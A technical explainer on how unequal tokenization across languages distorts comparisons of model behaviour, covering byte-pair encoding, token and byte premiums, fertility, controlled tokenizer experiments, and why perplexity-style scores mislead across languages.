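# How unequal tokenization distorts comparisons between languages in interpretability and safety evaluation of language models

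## How text is cut into tokens, and why languages differ

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Before the model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. A token is one unit from the model's fixed vocabulary, and it can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte (the eight-bit unit in which computers store text). *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compares seven tokenizers, released between 2019 and 2025, with vocabularies of about 50,000 to 262,000 tokens.

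Tokenizers split equivalent text into more tokens in some languages than in others. News text that takes 10 tokens in English takes 13 to 16 in French and, with one tokenizer in current use, about 140 in Khmer. This affects interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and safety evaluation, which tests how a model responds to harmful requests and similar pressures. Researchers in both fields count, average, rank or align their measurements by token. When such a measurement differs between English and Khmer, some or all of the difference may come from tokenization rather than the model.

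### Building a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding is the most widely used way to build a vocabulary, as Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval*. The algorithm starts from single characters and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a training text. It makes the most frequent pair a new token, then repeats the count with that token included until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose.

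Suppose the training text has twelve words: *the* six times, *then* three times, *that* twice, and the Portuguese word *ele* ("he") once. The starting vocabulary is the six letters t, h, e, n, a and l. Three merges follow.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 11 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 9 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 3 | then |

If the designer stops there, the vocabulary has nine tokens. To cut a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. *Then* becomes one token. *Ele* is a letter shorter but becomes three, because its letter pairs occurred only once and the vocabulary was full before they could be merged. Real tokenizers make many thousands of merges, but they still fill a limited vocabulary with the most frequent pairs, and English usually supplies most of the training text.

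Before any merging, most tokenizers split the text by a fixed rule, usually at spaces and punctuation. Merges never cross the boundaries set by this step, called pre-tokenization, so an ordinary token cannot span two words.

### Bytes and unfamiliar scripts

The nine-token vocabulary has no letter *s*, so it cannot represent the word *these*. Some older tokenizers replaced text they could not represent with a catch-all "unknown" token, which lost the original. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* that adding every character in the world to the starting vocabulary would require over 130,000 entries. Most developers therefore follow OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and start from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters.

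UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, uses one to four bytes for each character. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one. Accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic take two, and Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Burmese characters take three. Byte-pair encoding then merges bytes just as it merged letters in the example. Characters that were common in the training text soon get their own tokens, but the tokenizer has to spell out characters from rare or absent scripts byte by byte.

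Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found odd cases of unequal tokenization in GPT-2. The everyday Japanese character 言 ("to say") takes three tokens, one per byte, while the Japanese spelling of "Zeus" is a single token, presumably because of the websites in the training text. GPT-4's 2023 tokenizer splits a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, into nine tokens. Many of these are fragments of a character and mean nothing to a reader of Shan.

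### Units for comparing languages

Any comparison needs texts with the same content. Parallel text, meaning texts in several languages that translate one another, comes close to that. The token premium of a language is then the number of tokens its version takes, divided by the number the English version takes:

$$\text{token premium} = \frac{\text{tokens in the translation}}{\text{tokens in the English text}}$$

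A premium of 2 means twice as many tokens for the same content. The byte premium is the same ratio with bytes in place of tokens, and it does not depend on any tokenizer. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, computed it for 1,155 languages, with 5.10 for Burmese and 4.34 for Georgian. They split it into two factors:

$$\text{byte premium} = \frac{\text{bytes per character}}{\text{bytes per character in English}} \times \frac{\text{characters needed}}{\text{characters needed in English}}$$

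Character count and bytes per character can offset each other. In the measurements of Petrov and colleagues, Simplified Chinese needs only 0.34 times as many characters as English, at nearly three bytes each, so its byte premium is 0.93. Burmese needs 1.24 times as many characters, most of them also three bytes long, and its premium is 3.51. That is well below the 5.10 above, which comes from a different collection of texts, so the premium depends partly on the corpus. The extra bytes are also rather predictable. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the files with gzip, a byte premium of about 4 shrank to about 1.7.

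Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is an older measure that is still very common. It doesn't require parallel text, but it does require knowing where words end. Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese have no spaces between words, so their fertility is undefined unless another program first estimates the word boundaries. For such languages, researchers count tokens per character instead. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives tokens per character for all its languages. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, leave fertility blank for these scripts and give tokens per 100 characters.

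Tokens per character cannot be compared with tokens per word. Gubler reports 0.37 tokens per character for Thai with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 1.3 tokens per word for English with OpenAI's, and warns against comparing such values. Tokens per word can also mislead when the word boundaries have to be guessed, as in Chinese. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) gives Chinese between 1.8 and 2.4 tokens per word in formal text and ranks it as the most heavily split language in its set. On parallel news text, however, *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) puts the Chinese token premium at 1.03 for the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 0.95 for DeepSeek's, about level with English. Of these measures, only the premium compares how many tokens the same content takes in different languages.

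Fertility is an imperfect measure even for languages that put spaces between words. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite an Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Several tokens would be reasonable for a word that expresses a whole sentence. Fertility is also an average, so it hides variation between words. A fertility of 1.5 could mean that half the words are split in two, or that a few are split into many pieces. Meister recommends lines of parallel text as the unit for comparing languages, since the number of lines is the same in every language.

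### How large the differences are

The first large measurements date from 2023. Petrov and colleagues ran 17 tokenizers on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences with human translations in 200 languages. For the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used, the premium relative to English was 1.48 for Portuguese, 2.64 for Bulgarian, 3.04 for Arabic, 11.70 for Burmese and 15.05 for Shan. Tokenizers built for many languages reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. A tokenizer built for French used 1.20 times as many tokens for English as for French, but 1.58 times as many for Haitian Creole, a language that grew out of French.

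In the same year, Ahia and colleagues studied how this affected paying users. Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages, and OpenAI charged by the token. ChatGPT could also process only 4,096 tokens at once, so for most test articles in Telugu and Amharic, the prompt had no room for even one worked example.

Newer tokenizers are better, some much better. In *Hello GPT-4o*, OpenAI showed that its o200k tokenizer cut one short greeting from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 159 to 45 in Telugu. OpenAI's newer models still use o200k. Serval measured seven tokenizers of 2026 models on 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. The table gives some of the premiums.

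| Tokenizer | French | Chinese (simplified) | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| Claude 5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | – | – | – |

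The choice of tokenizer makes a modest difference for French but a sixfold difference for Khmer. The tokenizer that produces the fewest tokens for French and Arabic produces the most for Khmer. A researcher who repeats an experiment on a second model may therefore unintentionally change the size of the token gap between languages, and even how the languages rank.

A premium compares languages within one tokenizer, so it does not show how finely that tokenizer cuts text overall. Claude's tokenizer split the English corpus into 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers. Claude's French premium looks ordinary because the tokenizer cuts English finely too. Anthropic does not publish this tokenizer, so Serval counted tokens through the company's token-counting service.

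Among European languages the spread is smaller but still considerable. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured fertility (tokens per word) on parallel text in 25 languages and averaged it over six tokenizers. English had a fertility of 1.23, Spanish 1.46, Polish 2.25, Ukrainian 2.66, Finnish 2.99, and Greek and Maltese about 3.1. Greek ranged from 2.29 to 5.73 depending on the tokenizer. Gemma 2 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces, most of them recognisable parts of the word, while Qwen3 splits it into nine. Parallel text holds the content fixed but not the number of words, and Finnish, which has case endings where English has prepositions, packs more into each word. Ovcharov therefore goes too far in concluding from the parallel text that the differences between languages are due solely to the tokenizers.

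The evidence for African languages is weaker. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found premiums of 1.42 for Swahili, 3.14 for Yoruba and 6.76 for Amharic with o200k. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, and his sample is one short legal document. He also reports a Vietnamese premium of 4.45 for the 2023 GPT-4 tokenizer, while Petrov and colleagues found 2.45 for the same tokenizer. Legal vocabulary seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the way accents are stored might. Unicode allows an accented letter to be one character or a plain letter followed by separate marks, and the second form takes more tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) converts all text to a single form before counting tokens. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) gives some independent support for the high Yoruba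 figure. It used programming lessons and found that Yoruba had the highest premium of the languages it tested with GPT-4o's tokenizer, despite being written in Latin script.

### Where the differences come from

Unequal amounts of tokenizer training text cannot fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others. The effect of training text is hard to isolate in a working tokenizer, because the languages differ in their amount of text and also compete for one vocabulary. Arnett and colleagues removed both complications in a 2025 study by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on 300 megabytes of text in one of 97 languages, with the same method and the same range of vocabulary sizes. When they counted tokens on FLORES-200, the languages still differed widely.

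They next looked for features that went along with high counts. The overlap between training text and test text accounted for 24 percent of the variance, the average length of the tokens in use for 17 percent, and the proportion of spaces for 16 percent. Together the three reached only 30 percent. Since these were correlations, the researchers tested each by changing it:

- For seven languages with very high counts, they replaced the training text with text parallel to English. Token counts changed by about 1 percent on average. Ahia and colleagues had already trained tokenizers on parallel text in 2023 and found that the disparity remained.
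- They enlarged the vocabulary equally for all languages. Counts fell everywhere, but the spread between languages did not shrink significantly. When they instead chose a separate vocabulary size for each language, aiming at one common token count, the variance dropped to about 0.15 of that with a single shared size.
- They let merges cross spaces. Counts fell and so did the variance between languages, at every vocabulary size they tried.

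The differences between languages that remained after the changes to vocabulary size and the handling of spaces correlated with how many characters it takes to express the same content in each language and how many bytes UTF-8 uses per character. Tokenizer design can compensate for these two properties but cannot remove them.

These tokenizers were each trained on one language, so the result doesn't rule out harm from a low training share when languages compete for a vocabulary. Serval trained tokenizers with 50,000 entries on English and French parliamentary text and varied only the proportions. The French premium was about 1.82 with no French in the training text and 1.17 with a quarter French, and adding more French lowered it little further. A language's share thus seems to matter most when it is close to zero, as it usually is for Khmer or Shan.

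A third cause is the pre-tokenization rule, whose effect is easy to mistake for a lack of data. Regmi and colleagues built a Nepali-English tokenizer that produced more than four tokens per Nepali word, and adding Nepali text did not change that number. The cause was a rule inherited from GPT-2, which defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali, like Hindi, Tamil and Thai, writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classifies those signs as marks, not letters. The rule therefore splits the word at every vowel sign, and later merges cannot rejoin the pieces.

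Two tokenizers that differed only in this rule averaged 4.78 and 1.58 tokens per Nepali word. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5 to 95 percent changed the 4.78 average by 1.7 percent and the 1.58 average by 33.9 percent. Among the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, 63.3 percent of those the team could classify have the faulty rule. If such a model does poorly in Nepali, it would be a mistake to attribute its high token count to scarce training data.

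### From tokens to probabilities

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Every layer has one vector per token. Interpretability researchers study these vectors, called activations, and a sentence with twice as many tokens has twice as many of them. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. To write text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

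Surprisal measures how unexpected a piece of text was to the model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave:

$$s(t_i) = -\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its surprisal is the sum of theirs. Suppose one model processes *ele* as three tokens with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The surprisals are 2, 1 and 1 bits, 4 in total. Another model processes it as one token with a probability of 1/16, which is also 4 bits. Both models assign the word the same probability, but the average surprisal per token is 1.33 bits for the first and 4 for the second.

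### One sentence, counted in two languages

Petrov and colleagues show how the 2023 GPT-4 tokenizer cuts an English sentence and its Portuguese translation. The English becomes Have / a / great / day / ! and the Portuguese becomes Ten / ha / um / ó / t / imo / dia / !

| | Have a great day! | Tenha um ótimo dia! | Portuguese ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Characters, with spaces | 17 | 19 | 1.12 |
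| Bytes | 17 | 20 | 1.18 |
| Tokens | 5 | 8 | 1.60 |
| Tokens per word | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

The accent on *ótimo* accounts for the one byte beyond the character count. The word takes up three of the eight Portuguese tokens, so it carries 37.5 percent of the weight in any plain average over them, while its English counterpart *great* carries 20 percent in the English average.

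## When tokenization is a confound, a real cause or a stand-in for scarce data

Suppose a model does worse on the Portuguese sentence with eight tokens than on the English one with five. The extra tokens could be related to the lower score in three ways, and more than one can be true.

Tokenization is a confound when the model handles both sentences equally well and tokenization changes only the measurement. A reader then attributes the difference to the model or the language. For example, the average surprisal per token of *ele* depended on how many tokens the word took, although its probability was the same.

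Tokenization may also make the model worse at some languages. If the tokenizer breaks Khmer words into fragments that mean little by themselves, the model may learn Khmer less well. Tokenization is then a mediator, a factor through which a cause (here, too little Khmer in the tokenizer's training text) has its effect. People who write in Khmer really do get worse answers, so a correction that removed the difference would hide a fault in the model.

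The number of tokens may have no effect on performance. A model may be bad at Khmer because it was trained on little Khmer text, and it would then be just as bad with a better tokenizer. In that case, high fertility is only a proxy for scarce training data.

### Which adjustment answers which question

A language's share of the training text affects the outcome in two ways. A small share leaves the language few vocabulary entries in the tokenizer, so the model has to learn from fragments. Regardless of how the text is split, a model trained on little text in a language also learns little of it. Script affects both tokenization and learning. It determines the bytes per character and whether a pre-tokenization rule splits words in the wrong place, as with Nepali vowel signs. It also affects what a model can carry over from English, since a language in Latin letters may share the spelling of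 names and loanwords. The tokenizer also directly changes any score averaged over tokens, whatever the model has learned.

Suppose scarce text lowers a model's accuracy in a language by 20 points, 5 of them through the tokenizer and 15 by the other path. The full 20 points measure how much worse the model serves speakers of that language. A better tokenizer would recover only the 5, and estimating that gain requires comparing cases with the same training text and script. Adjusting for fertility would give 15, the loss that would remain with a better tokenizer.

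| Question | Hold fixed | Leave free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave differently in two languages? | Content, and a unit that does not depend on tokens | Fertility, training text, script |
| What would a better tokenizer change? | Training text, script | Fertility |
| What does scarce training text cost in total? | Script | Training text, fertility |
| What does it cost apart from the tokenizer? | Script, fertility | Training text |

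An adjustment for fertility, such as the one in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, therefore suits the last question. For the question in the top row, it would remove the real harm along with the measurement error. Even for the last question, it works only if no omitted variable affects both fertility and the outcome. Rich word endings could affect both, because they raise the number of tokens per word and might also make a language harder to learn.

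Study designs differ in how well they separate these paths. Comparing many languages within finished models is the weakest design. Comparing one language in two scripts is better, and training models that differ only in their tokenizer is the best available.

### Correlations across languages

The broadest correlational evidence comes from *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in five school and university subjects, professionally translated into 16 African languages. Accuracy in those languages averaged 30 points below English. For each of the ten models with a public tokenizer, they fitted a line relating accuracy to fertility (tokens per word) in each subject. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 fits. The slope was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each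 additional token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 points.

Fifty out of fifty is weaker evidence than it sounds because the lines reuse the same languages. A language with little text tends to get many tokens from every tokenizer, so a single underlying pattern could tilt all the lines. Lundin and colleagues say that fertility is confounded with the availability of training data and that they do not separate the two. Their results also include a difference between two models that fertility cannot explain, because the models share a tokenizer. DeepSeek V3 did 34.4 points worse in the African languages than in English, while DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did 22.9 points worse.

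The obvious remedy is to add a measure of training text to the regression. Chiu (2026) did this in *TokLens*, using seven models and 11 languages on a translated test of knowledge and reasoning. After controlling for model size, fertility had a weak negative association with the scores (p = 0.065), which weakened further when he added the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a stand-in for training text (p = 0.14). The share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole remained a strong predictor. But when he replaced the Wikipedia count with the share of the vocabulary in each language's script, fertility became highly significant (p < 0.001). The result for fertility therefore depends on the stand-in. The vocabulary share is a poor one because it is a property of the tokenizer, so controlling for it removes part of the effect being measured.

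Chiu's fertility values are inflated for languages written without spaces between words, because he counts any text between two spaces as a word. Japanese, for example, gets 37 tokens per "word" with the Gemma 2 tokenizer. When he dropped Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the share of whole words still predicted the scores.

Eleven languages are also too few to separate two predictors that move together. The variance of a regression estimate grows by a factor that depends on the correlation $r$ between the predictors:

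$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

In one of Chiu's analyses, the share of whole words and the size of Wikipedia have a rank correlation of 0.77. If we treat that as $r$, it multiplies the variance of their estimated effects by about 2.5 and the standard error by about 1.6. More data would shrink the error, but the number of Wikipedia articles would still be only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. Any effect of training text that the count misses can still be attributed to the tokenizer.

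That analysis used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all with the same tokenizer and mix of training data. Languages with more whole words gained more from size. A tenfold increase in parameters added 34.9 points in English and 25.8 in Hindi. Chiu calls this a controlled experiment, but it holds the model family constant, while Hindi and English still differ in both tokenization and training text. He acknowledges the problem and says that experiments that change only the tokenizer give stronger causal evidence.

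A null result can be just as hard to interpret. In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) had models sort 322 customer-support messages in 12 languages into three departments. The rank correlation between fertility and accuracy was −0.34 for an English-based model (p = 0.28) and −0.17 for a multilingual one (p = 0.60). Neither is significant, but with only 12 languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 in size to be significant at the 5 percent level. Each language had about 27 messages, so its accuracy was uncertain by 11 to 19 points either way. The study also measured fertility in tokens per character, which put Chinese among the three most finely split languages for the English-based model, although one Chinese character carries much more content than one letter.

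Khan and K S concede that a moderate negative correlation could still exist. Their summary still says that the weak spots are script groups, not token counts, but the data cannot show that. The multilingual model did worst on the Indic group, scoring 63 percent on Bengali, Hindi and Tamil together. Bengali and Tamil are also the only languages they class as low-resource, so the low score could reflect either script or scarce data. *PolyRoute* neither confirms nor contradicts *The Token Tax*.

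### One language in two scripts

Some languages are written in two alphabets, so researchers can change the tokens while keeping the words the same. They usually choose Serbian, because a simple rule converts its Cyrillic spelling into Latin letters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports about 2.3 tokens per word for Serbian in Cyrillic and 2.0 for the same sentences in Latin letters, a difference of roughly 15 percent. English needs about 1.2. Most of the gap between Serbian and English therefore remains when both are in Latin letters, and comes from the language itself or from how much Serbian was in the tokenizer's training data.

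Grammar, vocabulary and meaning are identical in the two versions, so this design removes most of what separates Khmer from English, but the model may still have seen more text in one script than in the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), a study of how Google's Gemma models represent Serbian sentences, argues that any large training corpus will contain the same concepts in both scripts because Serbs use both about equally in daily life. However, equal everyday use does not mean equal use on the web. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) compares Cyrillic and Latin forms of 8.37 million words from Serbian, Kazakh, Azerbaijani, Ukrainian and Moldovan, and finds that in each language the script that is less common on the web needs more tokens. A model that does worse in the rarer script may do so because of the extra tokens or because it has seen fewer texts in that script, so tokenization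 can still be a stand-in for scarce data, though to a lesser extent than between languages.

The conversion also has to be exact. In *The Script Tax*, Dixit and Dixit (2026) report a much larger effect when comparing text in two spellings, which they do not identify. One spelling took 6.7 to 6.9 tokens per word and the other 2.1 to 2.4. Surprisal per character was higher in the spelling with more tokens, by 19.7 percent for one older multilingual model and 47.1 percent for another. But when they converted text to the other spelling and back again, the result differed from the original by 31 character edits per 100 characters. An error that large suggests that the two versions may not have had the same content and that some of the extra surprisal may come from garbled words, though Dixit and Dixit take it as reassurance that conversion noise does not dominate.

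### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

The remaining option is to train the same model several times, each time with a different tokenizer. Each language's script and share of the training data then stay the same, so its results can be compared across tokenizers.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 models, each with a different existing tokenizer, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and ByT5. The ByT5 tokenizer splits all text into single bytes. The models had the same architecture, and each trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 percent English and 15 percent each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. A token that two vocabularies shared started training with the same vector in both models.

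The team then wrote 40 easy questions that most of the models could answer, such as the capital of France, and had native speakers translate them. The speakers also produced altered versions with typing errors, missing accents, text typed on a foreign keyboard and similar changes. Together with some mathematics and science questions this made about 5,000 items. The measure was the relative drop in accuracy:

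$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on original questions} - \text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on original questions}}$$

The average drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the tokenizer. Since the rest of the set-up was the same, this is direct evidence that a tokenizer can change a model's behavior, not only how its score is calculated. Typing errors and similar noise caused a larger drop in the other four languages (0.21) than in English (0.15). A spacing error in the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* ("number of days") shows how this can happen, because the Llama 3.2 tokenizer then produces gü / ns / ay / ısı, pieces that have little to do with either word.

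Neither fertility, vocabulary size nor the ratio of token counts between languages explained which tokenizers did well. ByT5 has the highest fertility but had a smaller average drop than most. TokenMonster was the most robust, with only 32,000 entries learned from English text alone, although its model was less accurate on the unaltered questions. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster does well because it tends to split a given word the same way wherever it occurs. If they are right, token counts don't measure the property that makes a tokenizer robust here. However, the existing tokenizers differ in many ways, so the experiment cannot confirm which difference is responsible.

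All five *TokSuite* languages had plenty of training text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for languages with little training text. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut trained 123 models of up to 1.27 billion parameters. The main comparison covers 54 tokenizers and 31 languages, whose shares of the training text ranged from 36.9 percent for English to less than 0.1 percent for Tamil and Catalan. The main outcome was bits per byte on parallel text (total surprisal in bits divided by the number of bytes), where lower is better.

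In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer affected the result more than retraining from another random starting point. The languages with the least training text were the most sensitive (rank correlation −0.52 between a language's share of the text and the spread of its results). Meister and colleagues also trained tokenizers on English only, on 6 languages, on 21 and on all 31, while keeping the language models' training mixture the same. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training always made the model worse in that language. The largest losses were 0.264 bits per byte for Chinese and 0.088 for Korean. Treating fertility as only a marker of scarce data cannot explain these losses, because the mixture had not changed.

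The size of the effect is harder to judge. The language of a text accounted for 99.4 percent of the variance in bits per byte and the choice of tokenizer for almost none, but this does not show that tokenizers contribute little to the gaps between languages. Part of the variance comes from measuring per byte, since the same sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese and 356 in Bengali. Any disadvantage that a language suffers under all 54 tokenizers would also count as an effect of the language.

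Meister and colleagues reversed the usual allocation by training a tokenizer in which the languages with the least text for the language model got the largest shares, with Tamil first. Tamil's fertility fell to 38 percent of its former value, but the model became much worse at Tamil, by 0.267 bits per byte. This was the largest loss of any language, although the total amount of training text was about the same. If high fertility were simply what holds a language back, the model should have become better at Tamil.

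Part of the reason was repetition. The models read their training data two to three times, as is common when a language has little text. The experiment run on fresh text throughout gave smaller losses:

| Language | Change in bits per byte, repeated text | Change, fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | about 0 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |

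One explanation is that longer, more specific tokens occur in fewer contexts, so the model memorises those contexts when they are repeated in training. The team did not isolate this mechanism, and one check limits it, because vocabulary entries that occurred 100 times or fewer in training could explain at most 13.6 percent of the Tamil loss. In a related result, when the tokenizer's training text drew on a much wider pool of languages, the model's average result on 183 languages missing from its training mixture worsened by 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte. Vocabulary entries for a language seem to help only if the model also has enough text to learn them from.

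The effect of a tokenizer therefore depends on how much text in the language the model was trained on, so the harm from tokenization and the effect of scarce data don't have fixed shares of the gap. My earlier split of 20 points into 5 and 15 would come out differently for Tamil and for German. *The Token Tax* reports a loss of 8 to 18.5 points per additional token per word, but for the same reason, a tokenizer that used one fewer token per word would not necessarily recover those points.

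### What a tokenizer swap also changes

Even in these experiments, changing the tokenizer changes more than how the text is split. Every vocabulary entry has its own input vector and, in both studies, a separate output vector. In *TokSuite* the vocabularies range from 259 entries to more than 256,000, so some models have about a thousand times as many of these vectors as the model that uses ByT5's tokenizer. Meister and colleagues kept nearly all vocabularies close to 128,000 entries, which makes the total number of vectors almost equal across those models. But these vectors hold nearly half the parameters of their main models, and a tokenizer with more Tamil entries gives Tamil more vectors to train on the same small supply of text.

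The tokenizer also changes how much text a fixed token budget covers. A budget of 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for Gemma 2. Altıntaş and colleagues fixed the token budget because training on equal amounts of text would take many more steps for some models than for others. They also trained four models on equal amounts of text, and found that the amount affected accuracy on the original questions but did not explain the differences in robustness. In the 54-tokenizer study, a language left out of the tokenizer's training took more tokens to encode, so the model typically trained on only 82 percent as much text in that language. This may account for some of the harm from leaving the language out. Retraining on equal amounts of text reversed one of the study's 25 comparisons between tokenizer designs.

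Whether equal text is the fairer condition depends on the question. A developer with a fixed computing budget trains on less Khmer text when Khmer takes more tokens, so for that developer the lost text is part of the tokenizer's effect. A researcher who wants to know whether fragments are harder to learn from has to equalise the text. For Tamil, Meister and colleagues also equalised the number of training tokens, and the loss from the inverted allocation shrank only from 0.267 to 0.233.

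Both studies used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The studies show that tokenizers can change a model's behaviour, but they don't estimate how much of a difference in refusal rates between two languages comes from the tokenizer.

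## Perplexity and its substitutes across languages

Perplexity is the most common measure of how well a language model predicts text. For a language with no benchmarks of its own, it may be the only measure available, so researchers often use it to judge which languages a model has learned well. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can change while the model's predictions stay equally good, as in the example of *ele*. Several replacements divide by a length other than the number of tokens, or don't divide at all. Researchers disagree about which of these, if any, allow comparisons between languages.

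### Five scores for one set of predictions

Take a text with $n$ tokens, $c$ characters and $b$ bytes. Its total surprisal is the sum over its tokens:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(t_i)$$

When the text is one sentence, $S$ is the sentence-level surprisal. The same name is used for a paragraph or any other passage that has a translation. Three other scores divide $S$ by a length:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{S/n} \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{S}{b} \qquad \text{bits per character} = \frac{S}{c}$$

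Lower is better for all four. Some papers report the average $S/n$ itself, which always puts languages in the same order as perplexity.

The fifth score, mean reciprocal rank, uses the order of the model's guesses and ignores their exact probabilities. At each position the vocabulary entries can be sorted from most to least probable. If $r_i$ is the place of the token that actually came next, then

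$$\text{mean reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

A higher score is better. If the correct tokens ranked 1st, 1st, 2nd and 4th, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.69. A correct token ranked first counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 90 percent or 2 percent.

Suppose a model assigns an English sentence and its translation a total negative log-likelihood of 60 bits each. The translation is in a script with three bytes per character, and the tokenizer splits it into many small tokens.

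| | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 60 |
| Characters | 80 | 70 |
| Bytes | 80 | 210 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Perplexity | 8 | 2 |
| Bits per byte | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Bits per character | 0.75 | 0.86 |

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The model looks much better at the other language by perplexity and bits per byte, somewhat worse by bits per character, and equally good by sentence-level surprisal.

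The size of each distortion follows from the formulas. For bits per byte,

$$\frac{\text{bits per byte in the translation}}{\text{bits per byte in English}} = \frac{S_{\text{translation}}}{S_{\text{English}}} \times \frac{1}{\text{byte premium}}$$

The same equation holds for average surprisal per token, using the token premium, and for bits per character, using the ratio of character counts. In the example, the translation would have a higher perplexity than the English only if its total surprisal exceeded 180 bits, three times the English total. It would have fewer bits per byte than the English if its total were below 157.5 bits, and fewer bits per character if its total were below 52.5 bits.

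The table omits mean reciprocal rank because it depends on more than total surprisal. But if every token has the average surprisal for its language, each token of the translation has a probability of one half, so at most one other vocabulary entry can be as likely and the token ranks second at worst. An English token has a probability of one eighth and could rank as low as eighth. Splitting text into more tokens therefore tends to improve this score too.

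### The distortion in real models

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English text, so it should be bad at Russian. *Apples to Apples?* (Yang, Arnett and Wilcox, 2026) scores it on translated sentences from FLORES and reports how often it preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The table converts the paper's surprisals to bits.

| GPT-2 | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
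|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 49.8 | 32.8 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Sentence-level surprisal (bits) | 143 | 401 | 359 | 362 |
| Grammar test | 97% | 54% | 43% | 50% |

Russian has the best perplexity and mean reciprocal rank, although GPT-2 did no better than chance on Russian grammar. Dividing the total surprisal by the average surprisal per token gives roughly 25 tokens for an English sentence and 110 for a Russian one. When a tokenizer splits text into letters or bytes, few continuations are plausible at each step. Each token therefore has low surprisal, but the Russian sentence has so many tokens that its total surprisal is two and a half times that of the English one.

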